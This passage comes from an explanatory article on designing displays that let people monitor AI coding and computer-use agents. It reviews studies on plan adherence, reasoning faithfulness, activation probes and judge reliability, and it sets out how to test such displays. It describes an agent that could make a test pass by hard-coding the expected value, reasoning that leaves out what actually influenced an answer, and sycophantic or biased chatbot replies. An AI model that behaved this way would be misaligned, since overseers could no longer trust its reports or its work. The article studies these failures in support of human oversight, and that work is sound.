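This display misses some bad repairs. The agent could add a line that returns 110 for the invoice in the test and leaves every other total wrong. All 240 tests would pass, with one program file changed and nothing irreversible done. Somebody would have to read the change or write another test to catch the error. The display also shows a mistake only after it has affected the work. If the agent studies the wrong part of the program for an hour, spending is the only signal that changes.

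Signals for files, permissions and spending are easy to keep current. Test results can be harder, because a full run may take many minutes, and a green result from before the last ten edits is misleading. Users can judge how far to trust the colour from the number of edits since the last run. The analysis takes an expert's time, but the same hierarchy would serve most coding tasks in a project. An agent that books travel or writes reports would need a different hierarchy, and there is no check for a report as convenient as a test suite.

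This may be enough for many users. But Furukawa, Nakatani and Inagaki found that people did better when an ecological display also showed what the automation intended, so this information may be worth adding if a good enough source exists.

### Showing a written plan

Many agents write a plan before they start, and some systems store one. The task record that Jin and colleagues propose, for example, stores the goal and constraints separately from the conversation. A display can easily read such a record. But an agent doesn't have to use its plan the way an autopilot has to use its target altitude.

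Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents depart from their plans. Three language models wrote plans for various tasks, and each plan then went to an ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one action at a time. A program checked whether the agent carried out every declared step in order, allowing any number of extra actions in between. The ranges below cover the three models.

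| Tasks | Runs that kept to the plan |
|---|---|
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% |
| Household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld) | 22–27% |
| Recorded web pages (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Working websites (WebArena) | 42–68% |

Agents followed longer plans less often. On the software tasks, they followed 33 to 48% of the shortest plans, but only about 4 to 16% of plans with six or seven steps.

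These figures understate how informative the plans are, because a single missed step counts as a departure from the plan. If an agent has a 75% chance of following each step of a five-step plan, it completes the whole plan only 24% of the time (0.75⁵). If a display showed this plan as a forecast, most of the steps shown would be right, but at least one would usually be wrong.

Agents also depart from plans that people give them. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four different models. The standard instructions told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, edit the program and then validate the repair. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test, especially on easy problems. Two DeepSeek models often tried to reproduce the fault before looking through the code. Devstral-small followed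 the four phases in order but added others, such as running the project's existing tests.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan loses influence as the conversation fills with error messages and file contents. When they repeated the plan every five steps, all four models solved more problems, although only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely. Compliance was about 13% lower, on average, on a harder set of problems, where a user would most want to know what the agent is doing.

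A departure from the plan is not necessarily a mistake. Each model solved some problems without the plan that it had failed to solve when given the plan. In many of these cases, the agent with the plan had written a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then kept changing the program to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped that phase and found the repair. A display should therefore show a departure in a neutral colour and let the user judge it.

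A plan may be most useful when shown beside what the agent has actually done, as a cockpit shows the target altitude beside the actual one. Liu and colleagues' method suggests this is feasible. They used fixed rules to assign each action to a phase. If the agent edits the program before any new test, for instance, it has skipped the reproduction phase. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the rules. A display could put the planned phases in one row and the observed phases in another, so that a skipped phase would appear as a gap. The rules suit coarse phases of software repair, though, and somebody would have to write new ones for other kinds of work.

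Engineers can also make the plan closer to the autopilot's variable by having ordinary software enforce it. In Oota and colleagues' alternative design, the software reads the declared plan and runs the agent through it in the chosen way, for example by giving one subgoal at a time to a separate worker. The display can then read the current step from that software, so whether people can read an agent's plan depends partly on how the agent is built. Success rose from 48 to 92% on the household tasks and from 36 to 44% on the software tasks. But the software controls only the order of the work. It can guarantee that a step called "reproduce the fault" runs before the next one, but not that the resulting test is any good. The models also often chose a type of plan that suited the task badly.

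A stored plan is simple to display but can easily go out of date. If the agent changes its plan while reasoning and does not update the record, the display will keep showing the old one. Jin and colleagues ask that an interface show its uncertainty when the system cannot establish the current state. For a plan, the interface could start by showing when the plan was last updated and how many actions the agent has taken since then.

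### Summarising the agent's reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they act. This text follows the agent's work much more closely than a plan written at the start, and another model can condense it to one line for a peripheral window. A line such as "Checking how the tax rate reaches the invoice" shows the developer what the agent is examining before it changes anything. However, the reasoning text may not be faithful, which is the term researchers use for text that reflects what drives the agent's choices.

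In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and, when a model changed its answer to match the hint, checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Even an accurate summary of that reasoning would usually have left out the reason for the answer.

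Another way is to remove a step from the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports results for 16 models on tasks such as judging the tone of film reviews and solving school mathematics problems. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74 to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but 24% on medical questions. More reasoning text did not by itself raise scores. On film reviews, Grok-4's reasoning mode scored lower than its ordinary mode.

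The reasoning may be true despite the low figures, because a model can recognise an enthusiastic film review without writing anything down, and removing a sentence then changes nothing. A person who explains why 7 × 8 is 56 would fail the same test because they already know the answer. On a task that takes hours, an agent must write down intermediate results to use them later, so its text is probably more closely tied to its actions, though neither study measured this. The hint experiment is the more worrying of the two for a display because it concerns the kind of influence a user would want to know about.

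Summaries also take more computation than the other text displays, because a second model has to read each new stretch of reasoning, and the Sidekick experiment found no benefit from text summaries in a peripheral window. Reasoning text seems more useful when the user opens it after another signal has raised a question. For example, a developer who sees a test file among the changed files can look for the agent's stated reason and compare it with the change.

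### Reading a model's picture of its user

A probe bypasses the text. It is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, which do drive the next word. Alain and Bengio introduced the technique in 2016, according to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), and an early attempt to build a display for ordinary users from it came eight years later. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, wanted to show people what a chatbot assumes about them. They worked with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available model, in four steps:

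1. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user had a known age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status.
2. After each conversation they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the activations at its last word.
3. They trained a probe for each category, such as "adolescent", to tell it apart from the others.
4. They tested the probes on conversations that they had kept back.

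Each probe is a single formula:

p = σ(x · θ)

Here x is the list of 5,120 activations in one layer and θ is a list of 5,120 weights learned in training. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The best probes were right 94 to 98% of the time on the artificial conversations.

That accuracy does not show that the chatbot uses the information, because, as *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* points out, a concept can be readable in the activations and play no part in the output. Chen and colleagues therefore pushed the activations in the direction associated with each category and checked whether the answers changed to match. Using a second set of probes trained for this purpose, they succeeded for 93 to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute. In one case, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting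 flights to Hawaii, but it said there were no direct flights after the researchers set its representation of the user to low socioeconomic status.

The probes used for reading changed the answers less reliably, in 80 to 93% of cases. A designer who wants both a gauge and a control may need a different probe for each.

The resulting dashboard, TalkTuner, showed the chatbot's current estimate of each attribute beside the conversation, with its confidence as a percentage, and let users change the estimate. Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used it to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time, well below the figures for artificial conversations. Averaged over all turns, they were correct 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

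The dashboard was supposed to show the model's estimate of the user, so it could be accurate even when that estimate was wrong. One man found that it listed him as female, which explained why the chatbot was suggesting dresses. Nearly half of the participants discovered biased answers by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day one after setting his status to low. Seven participants said the dashboard made the system more transparent, and seven worried about privacy.

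Chen and colleagues compare their dashboard to early fuel gauges, which swung about as the car moved but could still show whether there was any fuel. The comparison is fair for someone exploring how a chatbot behaves, but a person who glances at a gauge between other tasks has less chance to notice that it is swinging.

### Reading plans and goals

An agent's goal is harder to probe than a user's age because labelled examples of goals are harder to get. Researchers have made progress with simple cases. *ParaScopes* (2025) cites work from the same year by Marks and colleagues showing that models can represent goal states that guide what they write. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes probes that try to predict a rhyming word from the activations at the end of the previous line of verse. The rhyme is a simple kind of plan, since the model has to write towards it, but researchers can check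 it against a definite answer, which a goal such as "repair the program without weakening its tests" lacks.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the problem more directly. It used probes to predict an agent's coming actions from the activations of the model the agent ran on, GPT-OSS-20B. The agent had four possible moves at each step, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time when it used activations from after the model had reasoned about the move. It predicted sequences of five or more moves more accurately from activations from before the reasoning, which suggests that the model already represented a rough route and that working out the next move partly displaced it.

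This is good evidence that activations contain something like a plan, but the probe would make a poor display. A third of its forecasts for the next move would be wrong, and the harness receives the actual move a moment later, when the model writes it down. A probe is worth displaying only if it can warn of something several steps ahead, where its readings are weakest. A coding agent also has far more than four possible actions.

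Newer methods describe activations in ordinary language instead of a probe's fixed categories. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes an activation oracle as a language model that takes another model's activations and a question about them, and answers in words. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation in words and a second that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt version is close to the original, the description must have carried a lot of information about it.

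The evidence so far is against connecting such a description directly to a peripheral window, where the user would read what the agent "intends" in plain English. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that these descriptions make false statements about the text the model is reading, and that further training does not make these errors less frequent. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions from one such system were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. A description can therefore identify an activation but explain its meaning poorly.

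*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the example of a description that reads "the model believes it is being tested". Researchers can change the underlying activation and see the model behave differently, which confirms that some signal in the activation separates tests from real use. But the experiments would come out the same if this signal only indicated that the prompt looks artificial or has the format of a benchmark, so they don't establish that the model "believes" anything. Someone supervising an agent through a display would see only the description, with no indication of which part is untested.

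### Showing traits to users

Researchers have made the most progress with readings of a chatbot's character. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support. Before chatting, some of them saw a round chart that predicted how empathetic, toxic or sycophantic (eager to please) the chatbot would be. When the researchers asked for a trait at five different strengths, the requested strength explained up to 90% of the variation in the readings, but only 34% for the tendency to make things up. People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more but did not revise their designs any more than the others did.

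That is an uncomfortable result for a safety display. In a later experiment with 246 people, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested a chart that changed as the conversation went on. They calculated each reading as follows:

1. They collected activations from the model Llama-3.1-8B while it gave answers that showed a trait, and again while it gave answers that showed the opposite.
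2. They averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, v, is a direction in the space of activations.
3. At each turn, they took the activation a at the end of the user's message and measured how far it lies in that direction:

score = (a · v) / |v|²

For example, with the two-number lists v = (3, 4) and a = (6, 3), a · v is 30, |v|² is 25, and the score is 1.2. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that users could compare traits. The score is available before the model starts to reply, so the chart could update immediately.

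Each wedge of the chart extended further outwards the stronger a trait was, so the outline showed the chatbot's character at a glance. A second panel traced one trait over the whole conversation. The researchers expected users to overlook changes when so much moved at once, so after each turn the wedge that had changed most pulsed lightly, and a short message in the chat named the trait.

Participants chatted for ten minutes and then rated the chatbot on six traits. One group saw the changing chart, another saw a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions, and the rest saw only a list of the traits. Ratings were more accurate with either chart than with none, and more accurate with the changing chart than the fixed one. Both differences were modest, about a third of a standard deviation. The charts also made people less overconfident about their ability to predict the chatbot.

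Karny and colleagues measured the accuracy of the ratings against the same activation readings that the chart displayed, so copying a wrong reading would have improved a participant's score. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow and remember such a chart, but it can't show that they understood the chatbot's behaviour better. Testing that would require someone independent to judge the conversations.

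The researchers checked the readings separately, and the results were good for chatbots instructed to show a trait at a given strength. Their test with simulated conversations was less reassuring. Messages written to make the ordinary assistant more empathetic raised its empathy reading by 0.66 on average, but messages written to make it sycophantic raised its sycophancy reading by only 0.06. A user who saw a short wedge could not tell whether the model had not become sycophantic or the reading had failed to detect it.

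Participants were also told to watch how the chatbot's personality changed, so the chart was part of their primary task. And a coding agent's user wants to know other things more than its character. For example, a developer could not tell from a high honesty reading whether the agent will next edit the program or the test.

Once a probe exists, each reading takes very little computing, because the model produces the activations anyway. Keeping the probe valid takes more work. The best readings came from layer 20 of one Llama model in the 2025 experiment and from layer 11 of another in the 2026 experiment, so a new model requires new training data, probes and checks. The designer also needs access to the activations. Anyone can get it for an openly available model, but for most commercial agents only the company that runs the model has it.

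For now, a probe for a narrow, well-tested property could supplement a display of the agent's work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of models, suggests, for example, a warning that appears when safety-relevant features become active. Such a warning would have the usual weaknesses of alerts that appear only for exceptions.

### Proposals to apply ecological design to AI

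Two proposals apply ecological interface design to language models by name. Neither built a display or tested one with users.

In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) recommend ecological interface design as one of several remedies for lost productivity. They argue that tools such as GitHub Copilot have moved programmers from writing code to checking it, much as automation moved pilots from flying to monitoring. Their suggestions mostly concern the work itself. An interface could show how proposed code affects other parts of the program and which files the tool has taken into account. It could also present a suggestion at several levels, from an outline of the approach to the finished code, so that a novice could start with the outline and an expert could go straight to the code.

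These ideas don't require reading the model's goals, because software can trace the connections within a program. However, Simkute and colleagues also want systems to behave consistently with users' mental models, preferences and expectations, which fits poorly with the original method. Vicente and Rasmussen started from the work domain because an operator's mental model may be wrong. If five other files depend on a piece of code, a programmer who expects a change to it to be harmless needs a display that shows those files. The evidence that Simkute and colleagues cite for ecological design comes from aviation, medicine and driving, so its value for programmers remains a reasonable guess.

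In *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, Simões-Marques (2026) proposes replacing an agent's usual "processing" bar with a live map of how the agent has broken down its goal. The map has four levels: the user's intent, the agent's planning, the tools it uses, and the data and code underneath. It resembles Vicente and Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, but it describes the agent rather than what the agent acts on. Whether it can be built therefore depends on what can be learned about the agent. The harness can fill in the tools and much of the data, and the user's request can stand for the intent. The planning level would have to come from a written plan, reasoning text or activations, all of which have weaknesses. Simões-Marques relies on this level to show users when an agent has drifted from its goal.

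He also proposes showing the options that an agent rejected and how certain it was about each. Yet he warns in the same article that language models present faulty reasoning with great confidence, and he does not explain where trustworthy certainty figures would come from. A bar marked "90% certain" would look like an instrument reading even if the number had no basis.

His most practical suggestion is that the agent present its subgoals for approval before it acts. A developer could then reject "update the test to match the program" before the agent touched the file. This checkpoint interrupts the user, so it suits the start of a task or a risky step better than continuous monitoring. The agent may also depart from the approved subgoals. On software tasks, Oota and colleagues' agents followed their declared plans to the end in at most a quarter of runs, so the approved subgoals would need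 to stay on the display, next to the files and tests that show what the agent did.

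## Testing the display, including what happens when it is wrong

The Signal Rail and Orvlet have no published user tests, and the Sidekick experiment changed so many things at once that nobody can tell what effect its colours had. Testing a display properly takes several steps, and designers should do the first before paying for the rest because it is cheap and needs no working automation.

### Naming the states

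A good test is to show people each state in random order, with its text label hidden, and ask what it means. Grella proposes measuring speed and accuracy when people first see the Signal Rail, after they have used it, and again after a delay. The first attempt shows how much the design conveys unaided, and the delayed one shows what people remember. He would also compare full colour, monochrome and plain keyboard characters.

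The designer should record which states people confuse as well as how many they get right. If twelve states appear equally often, someone who always mistakes "error" for "waiting" but gets the rest right still scores 92%. This confusion could leave a failed job untouched all afternoon, while confusing "thinking" with "acting" would do little harm.

### Planting faults during another task

Naming a state on request is much easier than noticing it while busy. In the next test, participants work on a primary task while the automation runs beside it, and the experimenter plants faults at times they don't know. A reasonable procedure is:

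1. Choose a primary task that occupies the same senses as the real one. Programmers read text, so a spoken quiz would make a visual display look better than it is.
2. Prepare each run in two versions that differ only in the fault. Someone who steps in constantly will catch every fault, and only the fault-free versions can show this.
3. Include silent faults as well as ones that produce an error message. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* readily identified an agent's visible failures but often missed silent defects.
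4. Have people do the primary task alone at the start and end. Chang and colleagues put sessions without the agent first and last, and found no sign that practice or fatigue had changed the scores.
5. Compare the new display with the best one people already have.

The main results are the share of faults people detect, how soon they step in, and how much their performance on the primary task drops. Timing should start when the fault occurs, so that it includes any delay in the display.

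Average intervention time can be misleading because it leaves out missed faults. Suppose people using one display catch nine out of ten faults, after 60 seconds on average, while people using another catch only the four easiest, after 20 seconds on average. The second display has the better average but is clearly worse. Measuring the share of all faults that people correct before a deadline avoids this problem. The natural deadline is the moment when the damage becomes hard to undo.

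Knowing why people failed to act also helps. After each sum, Hameed and colleagues asked their students whether they had noticed a cue and what it meant. The researchers could then distinguish cues that students had missed, misread, or understood but chosen to ignore. A missed cue calls for a stronger signal and a misread cue for a simpler code, while ignoring a cue may have been the right decision. The researchers also separated wrong sums from sums that students skipped because they had switched to the other job. Without that distinction, a display that prompted people to leave the primary task at the right moment would seem to make them worse at it. However, asking about cues after every sum reminds people to look for them, so questions should be less frequent in a longer test.

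The choice of comparison display matters as much as the choice of measures. Seppelt and Lee's first cruise control experiment compared their display with an empty dashboard, so the value of the display's shape remained unknown. For a coding agent, a fair comparison might be a desktop notification whenever the agent stops. Another comparison display could present the same information as the new one in plain text, to test whether the shape adds anything. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that new vehicle displays must at first sit beside the existing ones, because instruments and training are so standardised. The test should then compare the old display alone with the old and new together, since the new one may draw attention away from instruments that people still need.

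### Why ratings cannot replace these measures

Participants in the Sidekick experiment gave all three displays similar ratings for trust and for confidence in their own accuracy, although they left about half as many errors with Sidekick. They did rate Sidekick as more helpful, so ratings sometimes match performance. But developers using ParallelPilot felt better informed without feeling clearly more in control, and drivers in He and colleagues' study were more satisfied with the display that made them passive than with the map that helped them anticipate trouble.

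Another problem with using trust as a measure is that more trust is not always better. A good display should lower a user's trust in an agent that is failing.

*Looks Fine to Me* separates how attentive people feel, what checking they do, and whether that checking reveals the defect. Some participants had evidence of a defect in front of them and misinterpreted it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, several said they hadn't realised they had stopped checking until an output turned out to be wrong. People cannot report a lapse on a questionnaire if they haven't noticed it. Ratings are still worth collecting because people will switch off a display that annoys them.

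### Too few sensors, or faulty ones

A display can pass all these tests and still depend on readings that are missing or wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen worried that operators might go on trusting an ecological display after its data had become unreliable. Operators may notice a faulty sensor because it breaks a visible relation, such as the mass balance, but they can also easily assume that a clear picture of the plant's constraints shows the plant's actual state.

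*The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999) compared an ecological display with a conventional one on a simulated pasteurisation plant. Sensor failures did not seem to impair steady control with either display. The ecological display helped people diagnose faults when dedicated sensors supplied its information about balances and functions. When software derived that information from distant sensors, the display still helped people detect faults and reason about them, but their diagnoses were less accurate. On average, neither display was better.

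Reising and his supervisor, Penelope Sanderson, also found that people diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and a full set of sensors. With a minimal set, performance fell more with the ecological display than with the conventional diagram, and the ecological display ended up slightly, but not significantly, worse.

Suppose a plant measures the flow at a pump but not where the pipe enters the tank. To draw the tank's inflow, the software has to assume that all the water arrives. If the pipe leaks, the display shows a normal inflow and a tank that fills too slowly. The operator can see that something is wrong but will probably look for the leak in the tank.

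St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, found more encouraging results when they gradually added noise to the sensors of a later version of DURESS. At every noise level, people with the ecological display reached their targets faster than people with the other display, and with fewer and shorter swings around those targets. The two findings are compatible because noisy readings scatter around the true value, so people can still see the trend, while a misplaced sensor can mislead them in the same direction every time.

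A status judge resembles Reising's distant sensors, because it infers from a screenshot what a direct check would read from a file or database. If Reising's result carries over, users may still learn from a judge's colour that something is wrong but be misled about the cause. Designers should therefore let users open the screenshots on which any verdict is based.

Users also need practice with that backup. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, studied how people adapt when an instrument fails and another could take its place. As the title indicates, training can make people worse at adapting. A user who has relied on a green light for months may not think to open the screenshots.

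### Frozen, late and over-optimistic displays

The display itself can fail in ways that call for different safeguards.

*A frozen display* keeps showing the last state after its data stop arriving. This can happen even when the display is animated. The Signal Rail's "thinking" pattern, for example, could keep moving after the agent had hung if no software reported the change. As a safeguard, the harness can send a numbered message every second, even when nothing has changed. If the messages stop, the display should turn grey and show how old its information is. Testers can cut the connection during the dual-task experiment and time how long people take to notice.

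*A late display* shows a state that was correct earlier. Late messages cause some of the position errors in the solution space diagram, for example. At 450 knots, a one-minute delay puts an aircraft 7.5 nautical miles out of place. Delays also add up in a display for an AI agent. If the agent acts every 10 seconds, the judge needs 5 seconds for each verdict, and the colour changes after four flags, the warning appears 35 seconds after the first wrong action. Each reading should show the time of the event it describes, because the time of the last screen update would make old information look current. Engineers can measure this delay without participants.

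*An over-optimistic display* is up to date but shows the work as better than it is. This is the hardest failure to detect, because messages keep arriving on time. The display needs a second, independent source of information. For example, if the judge reports that the agent saved a file, the harness can check whether the file changed, and the display can mark any disagreement. The display should also distinguish "not checked" from "checked, no problem found", such as by using an empty outline for the first and a filled shape for the second. To test for this failure, the experimenter plants a fault, makes the judge report success, and sees whether people notice the contradiction.

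### How many flags are right

A judge can also err in the other direction. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, of which 4 are wrong. The judge flags 90% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones:

correct flags = 4 × 0.90 = 3.6

false flags = 196 × 0.05 = 9.8

share of flags that are correct = 3.6 / 13.4 ≈ 27%

Nearly three in four flags are false, because right actions far outnumber wrong ones. Catching every wrong action would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 29%. Halving the false-flag rate would raise it to 42%, so a designer who wants credible flags should usually reduce false flags first.

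The same judge's flags are correct much more often when the agent makes more errors. If 40 of the 200 actions were wrong, 36 of the judge's 44 flags would be correct, or 82%. A test set with many faults therefore overstates how reliable the flags will be in ordinary use.

Designers also need many correct examples to measure a low false-flag rate. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on simulated customer-support runs, and the best one flagged none of 100 correct runs. That result is still compatible with a true false-flag rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, the share of its flags that were correct could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

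Detection rates also vary with the agent. *AndroidFlux* (2026) describes an error detector for agents that operate phones, tuned to avoid false flags. About 91% of its flags on single steps were correct, but it caught only 38% of one agent's errors and 70% of another's. Weaker agents tended to make more obvious mistakes. A detector that works well with one agent may therefore miss more of a better agent's mistakes, so designers should retest it whenever the agent changes.

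Some labelled data for such tests already exists. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) contains 8,509 actions from 1,000 agent runs, with human labels for how effective each action was. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts with people's on single steps, subgoals and whole runs. Designers should test at the level their display uses, since a judge that reliably recognises a finished task may misjudge single steps.

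### Which rule suits which fault

Sidekick's window turns yellow only after four errors in a row. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags all four actions in a given run of correct ones is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. The table compares this rule with two others, using the same judge and the same assumption.

| Rule for changing the colour | False alarms in 200 right actions | Chance that one isolated wrong action shows |
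|---|---|---|
| Any flag | About 10 | 90% |
| Four flags in a row | One in about 850 such sessions | Less than 1 in 2,000 |
| Five flags among the last ten actions | Fewer than one in 80 such sessions | Less than 1% |

Changing the colour after four flagged failures in a row suits an agent that is stuck. If every action fails and the judge flags each failure with 90% probability, the chance that it flags all of the first four is 0.9⁴, or 66%. On average, the colour changes after about five failures.

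A threshold of five failures in ten actions suits an agent that keeps failing but occasionally succeeds. An agent that gets three of every four actions wrong would nearly always trigger this rule but might not trigger Sidekick's.

Reacting to any flag makes sense for actions that are hard or impossible to undo, and applying the rule only to those actions limits false alarms. If 10 of the 200 actions are irreversible, the judge will falsely flag one about every two sessions, which most people would probably tolerate. The judge has to assess these actions before they run, so it cannot rely on a screenshot taken afterwards.

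The figures become much worse if mistakes come in streaks. When a page loads slowly, for example, the judge may mark several actions in a row as having had no effect. Suppose it still flags 5% of correct actions overall, but after one false flag has a 50% chance of wrongly flagging the next action too. The probability that four given correct actions in a row are all flagged is then 0.05 × 0.5³, or 1 in 160, a thousand times as high as before. The four-in-a-row rule would produce about two false alarms every three sessions. Designers should therefore measure streaks in recorded runs before they choose a threshold.

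### When judge and agent share a blind spot

The judge and the agent can also make the same mistake. If both misread a 1 as a 7 in a blurred table, the agent will type the wrong number and the judge will approve it. The judge's 90% detection rate is an average over many kinds of fault, and for this kind it is zero. No rule for counting flags can catch these errors, because the judge doesn't flag them.

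Mohammadi's experiment shows how an average can hide such a gap. He copied correct runs and added one fault to each copy. In one kind of fault, the agent paid a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible, but sent the same reply as in the correct run. For four categories of fault that left the reply unchanged, a judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it could not tell the two apart.

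When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all the faults in those categories. Mohammadi had also added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge caught one of these promises every time, but it still caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A majority vote of three verdicts from the same model brought no measurable gain.

A different model might not share the agent's blind spots, but it will if both work from the same misleading screenshot. A different source of evidence is safer, such as the cell's stored value in the blurred table example. Designers should also plant each kind of fault they care about and report a separate detection rate for each, along with the proportion of matching correct runs that were flagged.

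### Displays that are nearly always normal

Most experiments last an hour or two and contain many faults. In ordinary use, a display may look normal for weeks, and people change how they use it. A window that is always green encourages complacency, which means users check the automation less because it is usually right. If most of the flags are false, the window encourages habituation, a weakening response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. A stricter flagging rule reduces habituation but may worsen complacency, because users see longer stretches of green.

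People give less attention to information channels that automation handles, according to a review by Parasuraman and Manzey summarised in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026). *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that people watching for a signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight matters most in rare events, for which automation leaves people least prepared.

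It can be sensible to check a reliable agent less often. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* began by examining the system's work and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another said that a citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The interviews could not show how long this renewed care lasts.

The dual-task experiment therefore needs a second round after several weeks of ordinary use. The six-month study with DURESS II shows that long tests are feasible. The first fault after a long normal period gives the best evidence, because everyone who notices it will be more alert for the next. Each participant supplies only one such result, so the test needs many people. Even with 30 participants, if 15 catch the fault, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%.

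An organisation can collect more results by occasionally planting faults in copies of real work, where they can do no damage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly recommends measuring the quality of oversight while people work. Users should know about these tests, but knowing will probably make them check more carefully, so their detection rate may overstate how well they would do without the tests. If the rate still falls from 80% in the first week to 40% in the sixth, the designer cannot rely on people to notice the display and will need an alert or an automatic pause for the faults they miss.
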